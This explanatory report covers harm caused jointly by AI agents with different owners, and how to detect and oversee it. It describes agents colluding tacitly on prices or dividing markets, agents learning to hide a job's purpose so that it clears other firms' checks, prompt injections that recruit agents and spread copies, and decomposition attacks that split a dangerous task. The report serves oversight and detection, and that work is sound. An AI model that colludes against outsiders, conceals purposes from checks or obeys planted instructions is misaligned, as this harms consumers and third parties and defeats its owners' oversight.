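# Harm caused jointly by AI systems with different owners: how to detect and oversee it

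## What it means for AI systems with different owners to cause harm together

Joint harm is harm that several owners' AI systems cause in combination and that none of them would have caused alone. For some years, most AI systems only answered questions. Companies and private users now also run systems that buy goods, negotiate terms, book travel and write software for them, and these systems interact with others that belong to customers, suppliers or strangers. Together, the systems may therefore cause an outcome that every owner forbids, while each owner's records look ordinary.

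An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal somebody gave it by repeatedly planning and taking actions through tools. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, divides this cycle into planning, acting and observing. A language model works out the next step, the software around it turns that step into an action such as a search or a payment, and the result is fed back to the model. A chatbot that answers once has no such cycle, but many older programs do, including trading and pricing algorithms. Some of the strongest real-world evidence about joint harm concerns these older programs.

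An agent's owner is the person or organisation that it runs for and that can switch it off. Its developer is the company that trained its underlying model. A retailer that builds a purchasing agent on another company's model is the agent's owner but not its developer. Rival firms may well run agents on the same developer's model. Agents with different developers can also have the same owner. In the AI Village, a public experiment that Reid and colleagues describe, a single non-profit runs agents from several AI companies in one shared digital environment.

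The value of a piece of evidence depends on these distinctions. If many agents of one developer misbehave together inside that developer's own systems, the incident shows what such models can do in a group. But the developer could read every log and stop every agent, which no one can do when the agents have different owners. A simulation is even weaker evidence, because the researcher chose the agents, the goals and the rules.

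AI systems can also cause harm together without committing a crime. In *A Criminology of Machines*, Campedelli (2025) distinguishes deviant behaviour, which departs from technical or social expectations, from unlawful behaviour, which breaks a codified rule or a contract, and from criminal behaviour, which carries penal sanctions. Two agents that distort prices in an online marketplace without breaking any law are deviant, and a monitor that checks only for broken laws will miss them.

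### How separate owners' systems connect

For oversight purposes, two agents form a single system once one can affect what the other does or knows. Four links make this possible.

The most visible link between agents is the direct message. Agents need a common format for messages, and two open standards now supply much of it. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents find one another and hand over tasks. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, and it links different owners when the tool belongs to someone else. Reid and colleagues point out that even with a shared format, two firms can fill in the same field, such as "deadline", and understand different obligations by it.

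Shared tools and registries connect owners who have had no contact with each other. A registry is a directory in which an agent looks up tools or other agents. If a hundred firms' agents call the same currency converter, a fault or a hidden instruction in the converter reaches all hundred. Agents also increasingly add tools to these directories. Reid and colleagues cite research from the UK's AI Security Institute which found that the share of tools on MCP servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

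A third link between AI systems is their shared environment. Pricing agents in the same market read each other's prices, and agents that draw on the same reservoir or power line change how much is left for the others. These agents affect each other without exchanging messages, so a message log won't show the interaction.

Finally, one system's output can become another's input. A forecast, summary or dataset passes from one firm to another, often with no sign of who or what produced it. When these exchanges form a loop, a system reacts to the effects of its own earlier output.

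Firms do not always choose these links. A company may control every agent behind a service portal built for human customers, and a customer may then send their own agent to it. In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, banks and start-ups and found that few organisations were deliberately connecting agents to one another, even internally, and that most public-facing agents had narrow tasks and strict limits.

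### Four firms and a device

Harm can occur even when each owner's check works, as in this invented case. Firm A's agent drafts designs, firm B's runs simulations, firm C's buys materials and firm D's runs a workshop. Each firm's rules forbid any part in making a certain device, which is dangerous only when it combines a particular shape, operating setting and material. Each of these features also occurs in ordinary products.

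A's agent sends its drawing to B's agent in a direct message. C's agent uses B's results to make a parts list, finds a supplier through a public registry, and posts the job on an online marketplace, where D's agent picks it up. All four of these ways of connecting agents are in use.

| Firm | What its agent receives | What its check compares | Why the job passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, design | A brief for a housing with certain internal dimensions | The drawing with a list of banned designs | Many permitted products have this shape |
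| B, simulation | A's drawing and a request for the best operating setting | The request with a list of banned simulations | With the standard material, the design is safe at every setting |
| C, purchasing | A parts list | Each item and quantity with a list of controlled goods | The agent substitutes a cheaper material that is on open sale |
| D, workshop | A cutting file, the material and a configuration file | The object with a catalogue of banned products | It resembles a permitted product, and the setting is one unlabelled number among hundreds |

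Nobody in the chain has been careless. Each firm's rule concerns the device, and each firm's evidence concerns a part of it.

Joining records is worth much more than tightening any single check, because it lets firms refuse far fewer innocent customers. Some invented figures illustrate this. Suppose each firm handles 5,000 jobs a year and each of the three features turns up, independently, in one ordinary job in 50. If A refused every job with the suspect shape, it would turn away 100 innocent customers a year. A check for all three features together would raise a false alarm about once in 25 years. D can recognise both the shape and the material, and if it refused jobs with both, it would lose about two ordinary jobs a year. It could accept that loss and run this check alone, provided somebody had told it that the pair matters. Real features are seldom independent, since certain shapes and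 materials tend to go together, so the combined checks would raise more false alarms than these figures suggest, but the three checks would probably still rank in the same order.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe a similar case in which one narrow system plans research, another predicts the properties of molecules, and a third synthesises chemicals. Together, the systems can design dangerous compounds far beyond what any of them could design alone. The paper classes this as an emergent capability and acknowledges that the discussion is speculative. At the time of writing, they knew of no example among advanced agents that posed an obvious risk. Whether real groups of agents have such joint capability, meaning they can do together what no member can do alone, is an empirical question that the four-firm case does not settle.

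### Four ways the harm can come about

The same device can leave D's workshop for quite different reasons, and the reason determines what an investigator should look for.

One person may have planned all of it. A customer who knows what the device is places four orders, asks C for the cheaper material by name and tells none of the firms about the others. The agents do honest work, and only the customer knows the plan. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) states the general difficulty, which is that a safeguard that handles every request in isolation cannot distinguish one step of a divided task from ordinary use. Evidence that the four orders came from the same source would expose the customer.

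Alternatively, the agents act together for their own owners' gain, which can happen without any wish to do harm. For example, C's agent changes the material to save C money, unaware that B's safety result held only for the standard material. In a worse case, each firm earns a fee per finished job, and jobs tend to stall at somebody's check when their purpose is mentioned. Agents that adapt to what gets jobs finished may then stop mentioning the purpose, though no owner told them to. Systems that act together to outsiders' detriment are colluding, explicitly if they communicated about it and tacitly if each only adapted to what the others did. Reid and colleagues note that in price collusion, the familiar example, the owners usually profit and consumers pay. Such an owner has little reason to look closely at its own logs.

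A compromised system can also recruit others, usually through prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where an agent will read it and words it so that the agent takes it as an instruction. In the four-firm case, the supplier's entry in the registry might contain a hidden line that makes C's agent switch materials and copy the same line into its posting for D. Injection attempts have been observed on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents with many owners. Reid and colleagues report that Riegler and Gautam counted 506 attempts there in 72 hours, 60 of them duplicate posts from one actor. The count doesn't show how many agents obeyed. The number of separate owners is also uncertain. Security researchers could connect the site's more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people, so some of the traffic may have passed between agents of the same owner.

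The last way involves no cooperation. For example, a thousand purchasing agents like C's might each make a modest, lawful purchase of the same material on the same morning, leaving none for a hospital that depends on it. Reid and colleagues describe a version with a feedback loop, in which an energy retailer cuts its price slightly, many consumers' agents switch to it at once, the retailer raises the price to cope with demand, and the agents all leave for the next cheapest retailer. The standard precedent is the Flash Crash of 2010 in US share trading. Such coincidences are more likely when agents with different owners run on the same models, because the agents then tend to share blind spots. Kim and colleagues, whom Reid and colleagues cite, evaluated over 350 language models and found that when two of them were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

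Hammond and colleagues would distinguish this last way of causing harm from the device. They use "emergent" only for behaviour that the parts do not show individually, not for mere accumulation. The distinction matters for detection because accumulated harm shows up in totals, such as the volume of a material sold in a morning, but no total would reveal the device.

### Sorting failures by what the agents are after

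Hammond and colleagues classify failures among AI agents by the agents' goals and by whether cooperation is wanted. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that have the same goal. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some without being worse for the others. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, for example between competitors in a market.

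Researchers tested miscoordination with two language models for driving, one trained on American rules, under which drivers move right for an ambulance, and one on Indian rules, under which they move left. Together the models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Because the researchers deliberately trained the models on conflicting rules, the result shows that two sound conventions can fail when combined, but not how often this happens on real roads. For conflict, the researchers cite GovSim, a simulation in which Piatti and colleagues had 15 language models share fisheries, pastures and the right to pollute. Even the most advanced models of 2024 sustained the resource only 54% of the time.

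The three labels cover most of the invented cases. C's cheap substitution is close to miscoordination, since every firm wanted a safe product but B's assumption about the material was not passed along. The agents that learn to leave out the purpose of a job are colluding. The thousand purchasers are in conflict over a scarce good. The customer with four orders and the hidden line in the registry fit less well, because the harm starts with an outsider's goals, which the agents are used to carry out. Hammond and colleagues allow for this by treating vulnerabilities separately, as risk factors. For setting up detection, it is better to sort cases first by how the harm arises, because an agent's goal is hard to observe, while a common customer or a copied instruction leaves evidence.

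The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announced the taxonomy in February 2025, said that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged.

### Who can see and who can act

The four firms' chances of catching the device depend on what rules they share. Reid and colleagues distinguish three levels of shared governance, and the pair of interacting agents with the least governance in common determines which level applies.

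Under single governance, one owner governs all the agents. If A, B, C and D were departments of one company, a compliance officer could compare the four job files, change any agent's permissions and switch off any of them. Oversight would still be difficult in practice because agents work faster than people can review, and the reasoning behind a decision is scattered across several agents' records. A company may also lack single governance, since Reid and colleagues treat a division or even a team as a separate organisation if it governs its own agents and has its own interests.

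Under federated governance, several owners keep control of their own agents and accept shared rules. The participants may write the rules themselves, or an intermediary such as a marketplace may impose them. Each owner sees its own agents and whatever the others send. The operator of the shared infrastructure can see what crosses between owners, and anything else only if the agreement obliges the owners to hand it over. If the four firms dealt with each other only through one marketplace, its operator would hold the drawing, the parts list and the workshop order, and could suspend all four accounts. C alone can halt only its own agent. Once D has started cutting, C needs D's cooperation or a dispute procedure to stop the work, and both move at human speed. Where owners gain from collusion, Reid and colleagues argue that the agreement must make monitoring compulsory, because those owners will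 not volunteer for it.

Under open governance, there is no common authority, so no one can order all four agents to stop. The agents found each other through public directories, and each firm sees only its own quarter of the work, so no one can notice that the four quarters are part of the same job. A firm can restrict its agent to narrow tasks, treat every unfamiliar agent as a possible attacker and refuse work whose purpose it cannot identify. It can also join voluntary standards for identity and reputation, but these bind only those who adopt them.

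Reid and colleagues' own examples suggest that a firm can enter an open environment without choosing to, although they describe the level as the owner's decision. In one example, a customer sends an agent to a portal meant for people, which adds a system that the company does not govern. Researchers at Zenity Labs, a security firm, used a prompt injection to make an agent built with OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework, set up a new chat connection and take messages from an attacker over Telegram. This was a demonstration, not an incident, but any agent that can open new channels while it runs is exposed to the same attack. An owner who wants to know which level applies should therefore look at what the agent can reach before looking at what the contract provides.

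## Judging whether separately owned systems will act together at others' expense

Separately owned systems are most likely to act together where their owners profit from it. Rival sellers, the standard case, would all earn more if they all kept prices high, but each could earn even more by undercutting the others. High prices therefore last only if a seller that undercuts loses more later than it gains immediately. Economists express this as a condition on a repeated game, in which the same parties face the same choice repeatedly and can see what the others did before. The condition applies to any arrangement that its members are tempted to break, and an overseer can check it with a few rough estimates.

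### When acting together pays

The condition compares three profits per period. While all sellers keep prices high, each earns the collusive profit, C. A seller that undercuts the others earns the deviation profit, D, until they respond. Once all sellers compete, each earns the competitive profit, N. The result also depends on δ, the weight a seller gives to future profit. If δ is 0.9, a profit of 10 in the next period counts as 9 now, because later money is worth less or because the market may not last.

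Suppose the others respond to any undercutting by competing for good. A seller that keeps its price high earns C in every period, which is worth C / (1 − δ) today. A seller that undercuts earns D once and N from then on, which is worth D + δN / (1 − δ). Keeping the price high is at least as good when

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N).

With a deviation profit of 22, a collusive profit of 15 and a competitive profit of 10, collusion can last only if the weight on the next period's profit is at least (22 − 15) / (22 − 10) = 7/12, or about 0.58. The undercutter gains 7 at once and then loses 5 in every later period. At a weight of exactly 7/12, colluding and undercutting are both worth 36.

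Fast repricing makes the condition easier to meet because it shortens the time in which an undercutter profits. If prices change once a year, a seller that values next year's profit at half of this year's has a weight of 0.5, which is below 7/12, so it undercuts. If prices change every month, all three profits shrink to a twelfth, so the required weight is still 7/12. But the same seller's weight from one month to the next is about 0.94 (the twelfth root of 0.5), so it keeps its price high. When software matches a price cut within minutes, an undercutter gains almost nothing.

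Collusion also depends on how quickly rivals notice a price cut. If they respond only after k periods, the undercutter earns 22 in each of those periods, and δ^k must be at least 7/12 for collusion to last. A seller with a weight of 0.95 would keep its price high if rivals responded after ten periods, but not after eleven. Collusion is therefore easier to sustain when a public feed shows prices than when sellers can discount secretly.

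Fast pricing software can raise prices even when sellers don't threaten to return to competition permanently. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) model sellers whose software reacts automatically to rivals' prices. If one seller has faster software than the rest, all of them can end up with higher prices. If all of them use fast software, prices can reach collusive levels without the usual strategies of reward and punishment.

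Some arrangements hold even if the agents give no weight to future payoffs. In the four-firm case, an agent that mentions a job's purpose loses the fee and gains nothing, so D is no higher than C and the required weight is zero or less. This silence is more stable than a price cartel because no agent has a reason to break it. An overseer can create a reason by paying for disclosure. In the pricing example, a one-off reward of 10 for the seller that breaks the arrangement raises D to 32 and the required weight to 17/22, or about 0.77.

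The condition shows whether collusion would be profitable, but not whether agents will collude. Sellers that cannot communicate must still settle on one of many possible high prices and learn how the others react. Experiments are needed to find out whether software does this without instructions.

### Pricing programs that learned to collude

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two learning programs in a simulated market as sellers. The programs started with no knowledge of the market and exchanged no messages. Each used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method in which a program keeps a table of the estimated long-run profit of every price in every situation. Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered both sellers' last prices, so its table covered 225 situations and had 3,375 entries. After each period,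 it updated one entry using the profit it had just earned and the highest long-run profit the table estimated for the new situation. It picked prices at random at first and relied increasingly on the table over time.

Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome with a profit-gain index:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The index is 0 under competition and 1 when the sellers earn as much as a single owner of both would. If the monopoly profit in the example above is 15, sellers that average 14 have an index of 0.8. The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of learning speed and experimentation, and the programs ended up with an index between 0.7 and 0.9.

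High prices alone don't prove collusion, because a badly trained program may have failed to discover that a lower price would earn more. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites several studies that trace seemingly collusive prices to too little experimentation or to the learning rule. The difference matters to an overseer because better training would fix the mistake but not the collusion.

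Calvano and colleagues therefore compared each program's final strategy with the best possible reply to its rival. At the settings they examined most closely, both programs played a best reply in about half of the sessions, and across all settings the loss from not playing one was usually below 0.5%. The programs also punished price cuts. After one program cut its price, both charged less for a while and then gradually returned to the old level. When the researchers removed the programs' memory, which made punishment impossible, most of the extra profit disappeared.

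The repeated-game condition predicted the direction of these results but not the exact turning point. In this market, collusion requires a weight on future profit of about 0.40 if punishment lasts forever. As the researchers lowered the weight from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit-gain index dropped from over 0.8 to 0.16, and the decline began well before the weight reached 0.40. Collusion also weakened as the number of sellers rose, though it remained substantial with three or four.

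The most practical objection is that these programs learned very slowly. At middling settings they needed 850,000 periods on average to settle on a strategy. That is more than 2,300 years if prices change daily, or about 19 months if they change every minute. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that the time scale is an open issue, but point out that the programs started to raise prices long before they finished learning. An owner could also train a program in a simulated market before using it, although it might then meet rivals that behave differently from those in training.

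### What happened at German petrol stations

The strongest evidence from a real market comes from petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, found that the software raised margins, but only at stations with local competitors. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it.

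No public record shows which stations use the software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in how stations set prices, a method that two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe in an article of the same title. They measured how often a station changed its prices in a day, how fast it responded to competitors, and how it reacted to the oil price and to the local weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these four measures shifted within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017. Well-run stations might both adopt earlier and earn more, so the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted to predict each station's decision. They estimated that adoption raised a station's margin by about 15% on average. In areas with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher where all had adopted than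 where none had.

Some sources still cite lower figures for the same study. Hammond and colleagues give 28% for areas with two stations, a figure from a 2020 draft, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, attributes that number to the published article. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) already put it at about 38% in a January 2021 draft. The figure of almost 40% comes from Clark and Ershov, who give it for the version the journal accepted.

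The pattern across areas is better evidence of reduced competition than the size of the increase. If the software merely predicted demand better, a station without competitors and a lone adopter among rivals should also have gained, but neither did. Assad and colleagues also found in the 2021 draft that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in an area had adopted. By then, stations had become more likely to match a rival's price cut at once, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Matching cuts this quickly makes undercutting unprofitable, and the delay suggests that commercial software may learn to do it in far less time than the simulated programs needed.

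German law also made it easy for software to monitor the stations. Since August 2013, every station has had to report its price changes in real time to a federal office, which passes them on to consumer apps. The rule was meant to help drivers find cheap petrol, but it also lets a program detect a competitor's price cut immediately.

The study has one large gap for anyone concerned with separately owned systems, because nobody knows whether rival stations bought the same software. If they did, the supplier may have acted as a hub, gathering competitors' data and coordinating their prices, perhaps without any of them realising. If they didn't, independently built programs adapted to each other. Clark and Ershov therefore recommend a census of pricing software. They also say they know of no direct evidence that any of the companies behaved anticompetitively. According to the 2025 review, how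 far the finding applies to other markets is also disputed.

### Language models as sellers

The objection about slow learning doesn't apply to language models, because they come already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents built on GPT-4 compete in the same kind of market as Calvano's programs. In each period, an agent saw the prices, its own sales and its own profits for up to 100 past periods, along with notes it had written for itself, and then set a price. The agents could not send each other messages, and they were not told that their competitor was a computer.

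The researchers tested two sets of instructions, each in 21 runs of 300 periods. Both told the agent to put long-run profit first and to explore different pricing strategies. One warned against actions that would undermine profitability, while the other encouraged risky experiments and pointed out that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Prices ended up above the competitive level under both sets. The instructions with the warning led to markedly higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level, and to profits close to a monopolist's.

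The agents kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences from their plans mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs to an early period, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and erased its other notes. The agent then charged substantially more. An agent's written plans are therefore worth keeping as evidence, but not as a full account of its reasons. Turpin and colleagues, whom Lee cites, show that a model's stated reasoning need not match the process that produced its action.

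Both sets of instructions led to high prices, although neither mentioned cooperation or retaliation, and an inspector who read them would probably have approved both. The size of the effect depended so much on wording that the result cannot predict how large it would be among real firms' agents, and an overseer who tests one set of instructions learns little about another.

Explicitly prohibiting collusion may not help either. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which pairs of newer models decided how much to produce rather than what to charge. Instructions not to collude did not reduce collusion, but an external enforcement mechanism did.

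The August 2026 version of Fish and colleagues' paper reports similar results with a better model, GPT-5.2 at a high level of reasoning. The findings also held when the researchers added noise, made demand unequal, mixed different pricing agents or told the agents to discount the future. An owner therefore cannot rely on an agent to compete just because it was told to discount the future, even though the repeated-game condition suggests that impatience should help.

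AI systems can also collude by dividing up markets, which a price monitor would not look for. In a study by Lin and colleagues that Lee summarises, two firms run by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o agents could each produce two goods. Without exchanging messages, each firm withdrew from the market for the good that the other could make more cheaply. This leaves buyers with less choice, and outsiders would find it hard to distinguish from ordinary specialisation.

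All these results come from simulations, but companies have begun to use generative AI for pricing. Fish and colleagues name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods. These examples show that the setting is realistic, but not that the companies' tools collude.

### Whether different models fail to coordinate

Most of these experiments had near-identical systems compete, whereas rival firms may buy from different suppliers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, a 2026 paper, examines whether collusion survives such differences. There are good reasons to doubt that it does. Two copies of a model may settle on the same price simply because they reason alike. Owners may also differ in patience, and under the repeated-game condition, an arrangement that needs every member lasts only if it suits the least patient one.

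Lee tested mixed markets directly, using the cheapest available model from each of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. In each market, four sellers set prices for 200 periods without communicating. Lee tested each model with all four sellers using it, each pair of models with two sellers using each, and all four models together with one seller using each. Lee ran each combination 20 times.

The results varied far more between models than between mixed and uniform markets. On the profit-gain index, all-Claude markets reached 0.79, all-Gemini markets 0.72 and all-DeepSeek markets 0.24, while all-GPT markets gained nothing. As a group, the mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than the uniform ones, and only the market with all four models fell significantly below the uniform average. Which models were present mattered more. Gemini opened at the highest price, and markets that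 contained it were more collusive than the uniform markets of the same models. Claude opened lower and followed its rivals down, which made markets that contained it less collusive by the same comparison.

Sellers in Lee's market could gain in the short term by undercutting the others. A seller earns 0.20 per period if all four charge the monopoly price, 0.34 if it alone cuts its price to 1.50, and 0.08 under competition. For collusion to be more profitable than that price cut, a seller must therefore give next period's profit at least about 0.54 times the weight of current profit, compared with about 0.40 in Calvano's market with two sellers. More competitors made collusion harder, as theory predicts, but did not prevent it.

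In Lee's mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini pulled prices up but profited less than the sellers that priced a few cents below it. Once a market had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut only about one time in five. An investigator who pursued the most profitable firm would therefore miss the one that set the high price. This also complicates liability, which under competition law usually depends on an agreement.

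The other result is that harm to buyers may not show up in profits. GPT markets scored no gain on the index because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level and buyers went elsewhere. Two GPT sellers were enough to stop any market from settling. Hammond and colleagues describe a similar case between real sellers. In 2011, two simple pricing bots on Amazon responded to each other's prices until both offered a biology textbook for about $24 million. That episode was harmless, but a monitor that looked only for high profits or stable prices would have missed it.

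Lee's agents were small models at their lowest reasoning settings, and they were all sellers in one simulated market, so the ranking of developers may not carry over to larger models. The broader finding has some independent support, since Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also found that pairs of models from different developers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

In the 2022 essay *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion*, Eric Drexler, a researcher on advanced technologies, made the most general case for relying on diversity. He argued that even very capable AI systems will not inevitably collude, and that people can arrange conditions that make collusion fail. There should be many systems, with different training, knowledge and tasks, little shared history and few chances to communicate. Some should have the job of finding fault with others. A conspiracy then depends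 on the silence of many systems that have no way to establish trust, and one honest report can expose it.

The strength of the argument depends on how independent the systems are. If ten systems each had a one-in-five chance of exposing a scheme, independently of the others, it would stay hidden only about 11% of the time. If they shared so many blind spots that they amounted to two independent systems, it would stay hidden 64% of the time. Kim and colleagues reported that language models often make the same mistakes, which is a serious problem for a plan based on diversity because systems with different brand names can't be assumed to be independent.

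Drexler's conditions also require somebody who can impose them. A single owner of all the agents can, a marketplace operator partly can, and under open governance nobody can. Markets also inherently lack several of the conditions, since competitors meet repeatedly, remember past prices and signal to each other with each new price. Lee's results count against the hope that a mix of suppliers will prevent collusion on its own. They do not refute Drexler, because the sellers had no critic among them and no reward for disclosure.

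### Agents recruited by what they read

Incentives do not explain every case in which agents act together. An agent may obey an instruction hidden in outside material, such as a web page or another agent's message, and work against its own owner. No calculation of the owner's profits would predict this. It can happen because a language model receives its owner's instructions and outside material as text in the same stream, and has no fully reliable way to tell which parts it should obey.

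Recruitment becomes a joint problem when the instruction also makes the agent publish a copy of it where other owners' agents will read it, as the hidden line did in the four-firm case. An agent that saves the instruction in its long-term memory may follow it again after the original post is gone. Agents that read the same instruction can act together without sharing a goal or knowing about each other.

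Such a chain grows if each copy leads to more than one new copy on average. Suppose 200 agents read each copy. If one in 100 obeys and reposts it, each copy leads to two more, and the number of new copies doubles every round. If only one in 400 does, each copy leads to half a copy on average, and the chain dies out after about two copies in total. A filter can therefore stop an outbreak even if it misses some attacks, and so can a rule that agents may not republish text from unknown sources.

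Riegler and Gautam found injection attempts on Moltbook, so the first step of this process does happen outside laboratories. To judge the danger, an overseer would also need to know how many agents read each text, how many passed it on and who owned them. The site's known owners may have had nearly 90 agents each on average, so a chain of a hundred agents there might involve only one or two owners.

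*When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (Ren and colleagues, 2025) simulates what a recruited group could do. The researchers had groups of malicious agents spread misinformation on a social network and commit fraud in online shopping. Decentralised groups, whose members made their own decisions, did more damage than centrally directed ones. In simulations, agents have also coordinated to get round safeguards.

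The result weakens the hope that overseers could stop a malicious group by finding its leader. It does not show how easily ordinary agents would join such a group, because the researchers gave the agents harmful goals from the start. They also ran all the agents themselves, so the simulation leaves out the differences in software, permissions and rules between separate owners. Those differences might slow a malicious group, and would certainly slow anyone trying to stop it.

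### Checklist for a given deployment

An overseer who has to judge a particular set of connected systems can start with these questions.

- Who profits if the systems act together, and would any owner profit by breaking ranks? Estimate the three profits and work out the required weight on the future. If nobody gains by leaving, assume that the arrangement will last.
- How quickly can each system see and respond to what the others do? Public data and responses within minutes favour collusion, while private terms and slow updates work against it.
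- How many independent suppliers stand behind the owners? Ask every owner for its model, its software vendor and its data sources. Ten firms that use the same pricing service may amount to one system.
- Do the agents behave differently when their instructions change slightly? Try several ordinary wordings, and do not accept a written ban on collusion as a safeguard.
- What would outsiders lose? Measure prices, choice and availability as well as the owners' profits, since statistical tests for collusion can miss harm from which no owner gains.
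- Can text from one owner's agent reach another's, and can the receiving agent publish or store it? If so, find out how often agents obey planted instructions and how many others would see each copy.
- Is there anyone who can reward disclosure, separate the agents or change the rules for all of them? If not, a variety of models is weak protection.

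## Judging whether a group of systems can invent or do what no member can

A group of agents is more dangerous if it can do something none of its members could do alone. Developers test their own models and owners test their own agents, so these tests can all miss a joint capability that appears once the agents connect. Simple arithmetic shows when to expect such a capability.

### How the abilities of several agents combine

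Suppose a task has four steps, all of which must succeed, and each step has a specialist agent. Each specialist succeeds 90% of the time on its own step and 20% of the time on the others. A specialist that attempts the whole task alone succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or about 0.7%. If each agent does only its own step, the four together succeed with probability 0.9⁴, or 66%. Handovers between agents can also fail. If each of the three handovers works 90% of the time, the group's success rate drops to 48%. Each handover would have to fail almost 80% of the time before the group did no better than a lone specialist.

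An evaluator who tested the four agents separately would record a success rate below 1% for each, and might well approve them all.

A better single agent can remove the group's advantage. A generalist that succeeds at each step 83% of the time completes about 47% of the tasks, almost as many as the group. Persistence has a similar effect. A specialist that makes 90 independent attempts, and can tell when one has worked, succeeds at least once about 48% of the time. If it can check each step and repeat only the one that failed, it needs an average of about 16 tries at individual steps to finish the task. A group's advantage in skill is therefore greatest when each attempt takes a lot of resources or mistakes stay hidden until the end.

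Differences in access are harder to overcome than differences in skill. No amount of skill or repetition replaces a workshop, a password, a purchasing account or a private dataset. If the specialists lack the means to do each other's steps, their 20% becomes zero and none of them can finish alone, while the group still succeeds 48% of the time. In the four-firm case, as AI improves, one strong model might learn to design the part, simulate it and write the parts list, so the firms might no longer need to combine those skills, but only D's agent can run D's machines. An overseer should therefore list what each agent can access as well as what it is good at.

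### The hypothesis that general capability will first appear in a network

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind apply the same reasoning to general intelligence. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform any task that people routinely perform. Most safety methods assume that a single model will reach this level first, in which case its developer can test and correct it before release. Tomašev and colleagues argue that general capability may instead appear first across a network of agents, none of which has it alone, and they call this a patchwork AGI.

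In such a network, agents pass each task to whichever agent does it best, divide up tasks that no single agent can do alone, or buy skills from each other. In one of the paper's examples, agents produce a financial report together. One coordinates the work, another searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth analyses them with code. The network might also hire people for narrow jobs, such as physical work, while the agents still set the goals.

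The hypothesis requires agents with different strengths, which Tomašev and colleagues expect because agents differ in training, tools and surrounding software, and because firms prefer a cheap specialised model when it is good enough. Agents must also be able to find and understand each other, so they suggest that shared standards such as MCP and A2A may matter as much as the agents' own skills. Connecting agents also has to be cheap. If it stays expensive, the network will remain sparse and general capability will come later. The network could grow faster than its safety measures if the cost falls to almost nothing.

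The group's abilities could also improve suddenly without any developer releasing a new model, for example if somebody introduced a better program for distributing tasks among agents that are already running. A rule that requires tests only when a model changes would miss this.

One weakness of the hypothesis is that single models may improve too quickly for the patchwork to matter. Tomašev and colleagues start from the observation that most models could not reliably complete software tasks that take a person three hours, but this is already out of date. By spring 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures such limits, put the limit for the strongest model it had tested at 16 hours or more. The arithmetic above also supports this objection, since a good enough general model can do the work alone. The economic argument still holds, because firms may prefer several cheap agents to one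 expensive one.

Another weakness is that open networks of this kind are still hard to build. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, propose one in which agents on many people's devices find each other without a central platform. They argue that existing file-sharing technology is not enough, because a computer can look up a file by its exact identifier, but an agent that needs help with a dataset must describe the job in terms that strangers' agents can interpret, then check who is responsible for those agents and what code they run. Their evidence comes from simulations and measurements from a prototype, not from a working network.

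Tomašev and colleagues also see an advantage in a patchwork, because people can watch and regulate the transactions between agents more easily than the inner workings of a single model. This is plausible for the controlled marketplaces they propose, where an operator can see the transactions and halt them. Under open governance, there is no such operator. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that there may be no clear moment when a patchwork AGI arrives, and suggest tracking which tasks groups routinely complete that no member can.

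An overseer who doubts that a network of AI systems could be generally intelligent still has reason to worry about joint capability, because a joint harm may require the network to have only one dangerous ability, not to be good at almost everything.

### When teams do worse than one agent

Both the arithmetic and the hypothesis assume that a group uses its members' strengths. Experiments show that groups often fail to do this. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In one, the agents worked separately and a program simply joined their answers. In the others, a coordinator directed the agents, the agents discussed the task among themselves, or the team combined the two methods.

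The results depended heavily on the task, as average success rates on four of the six benchmarks show.

| Task | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

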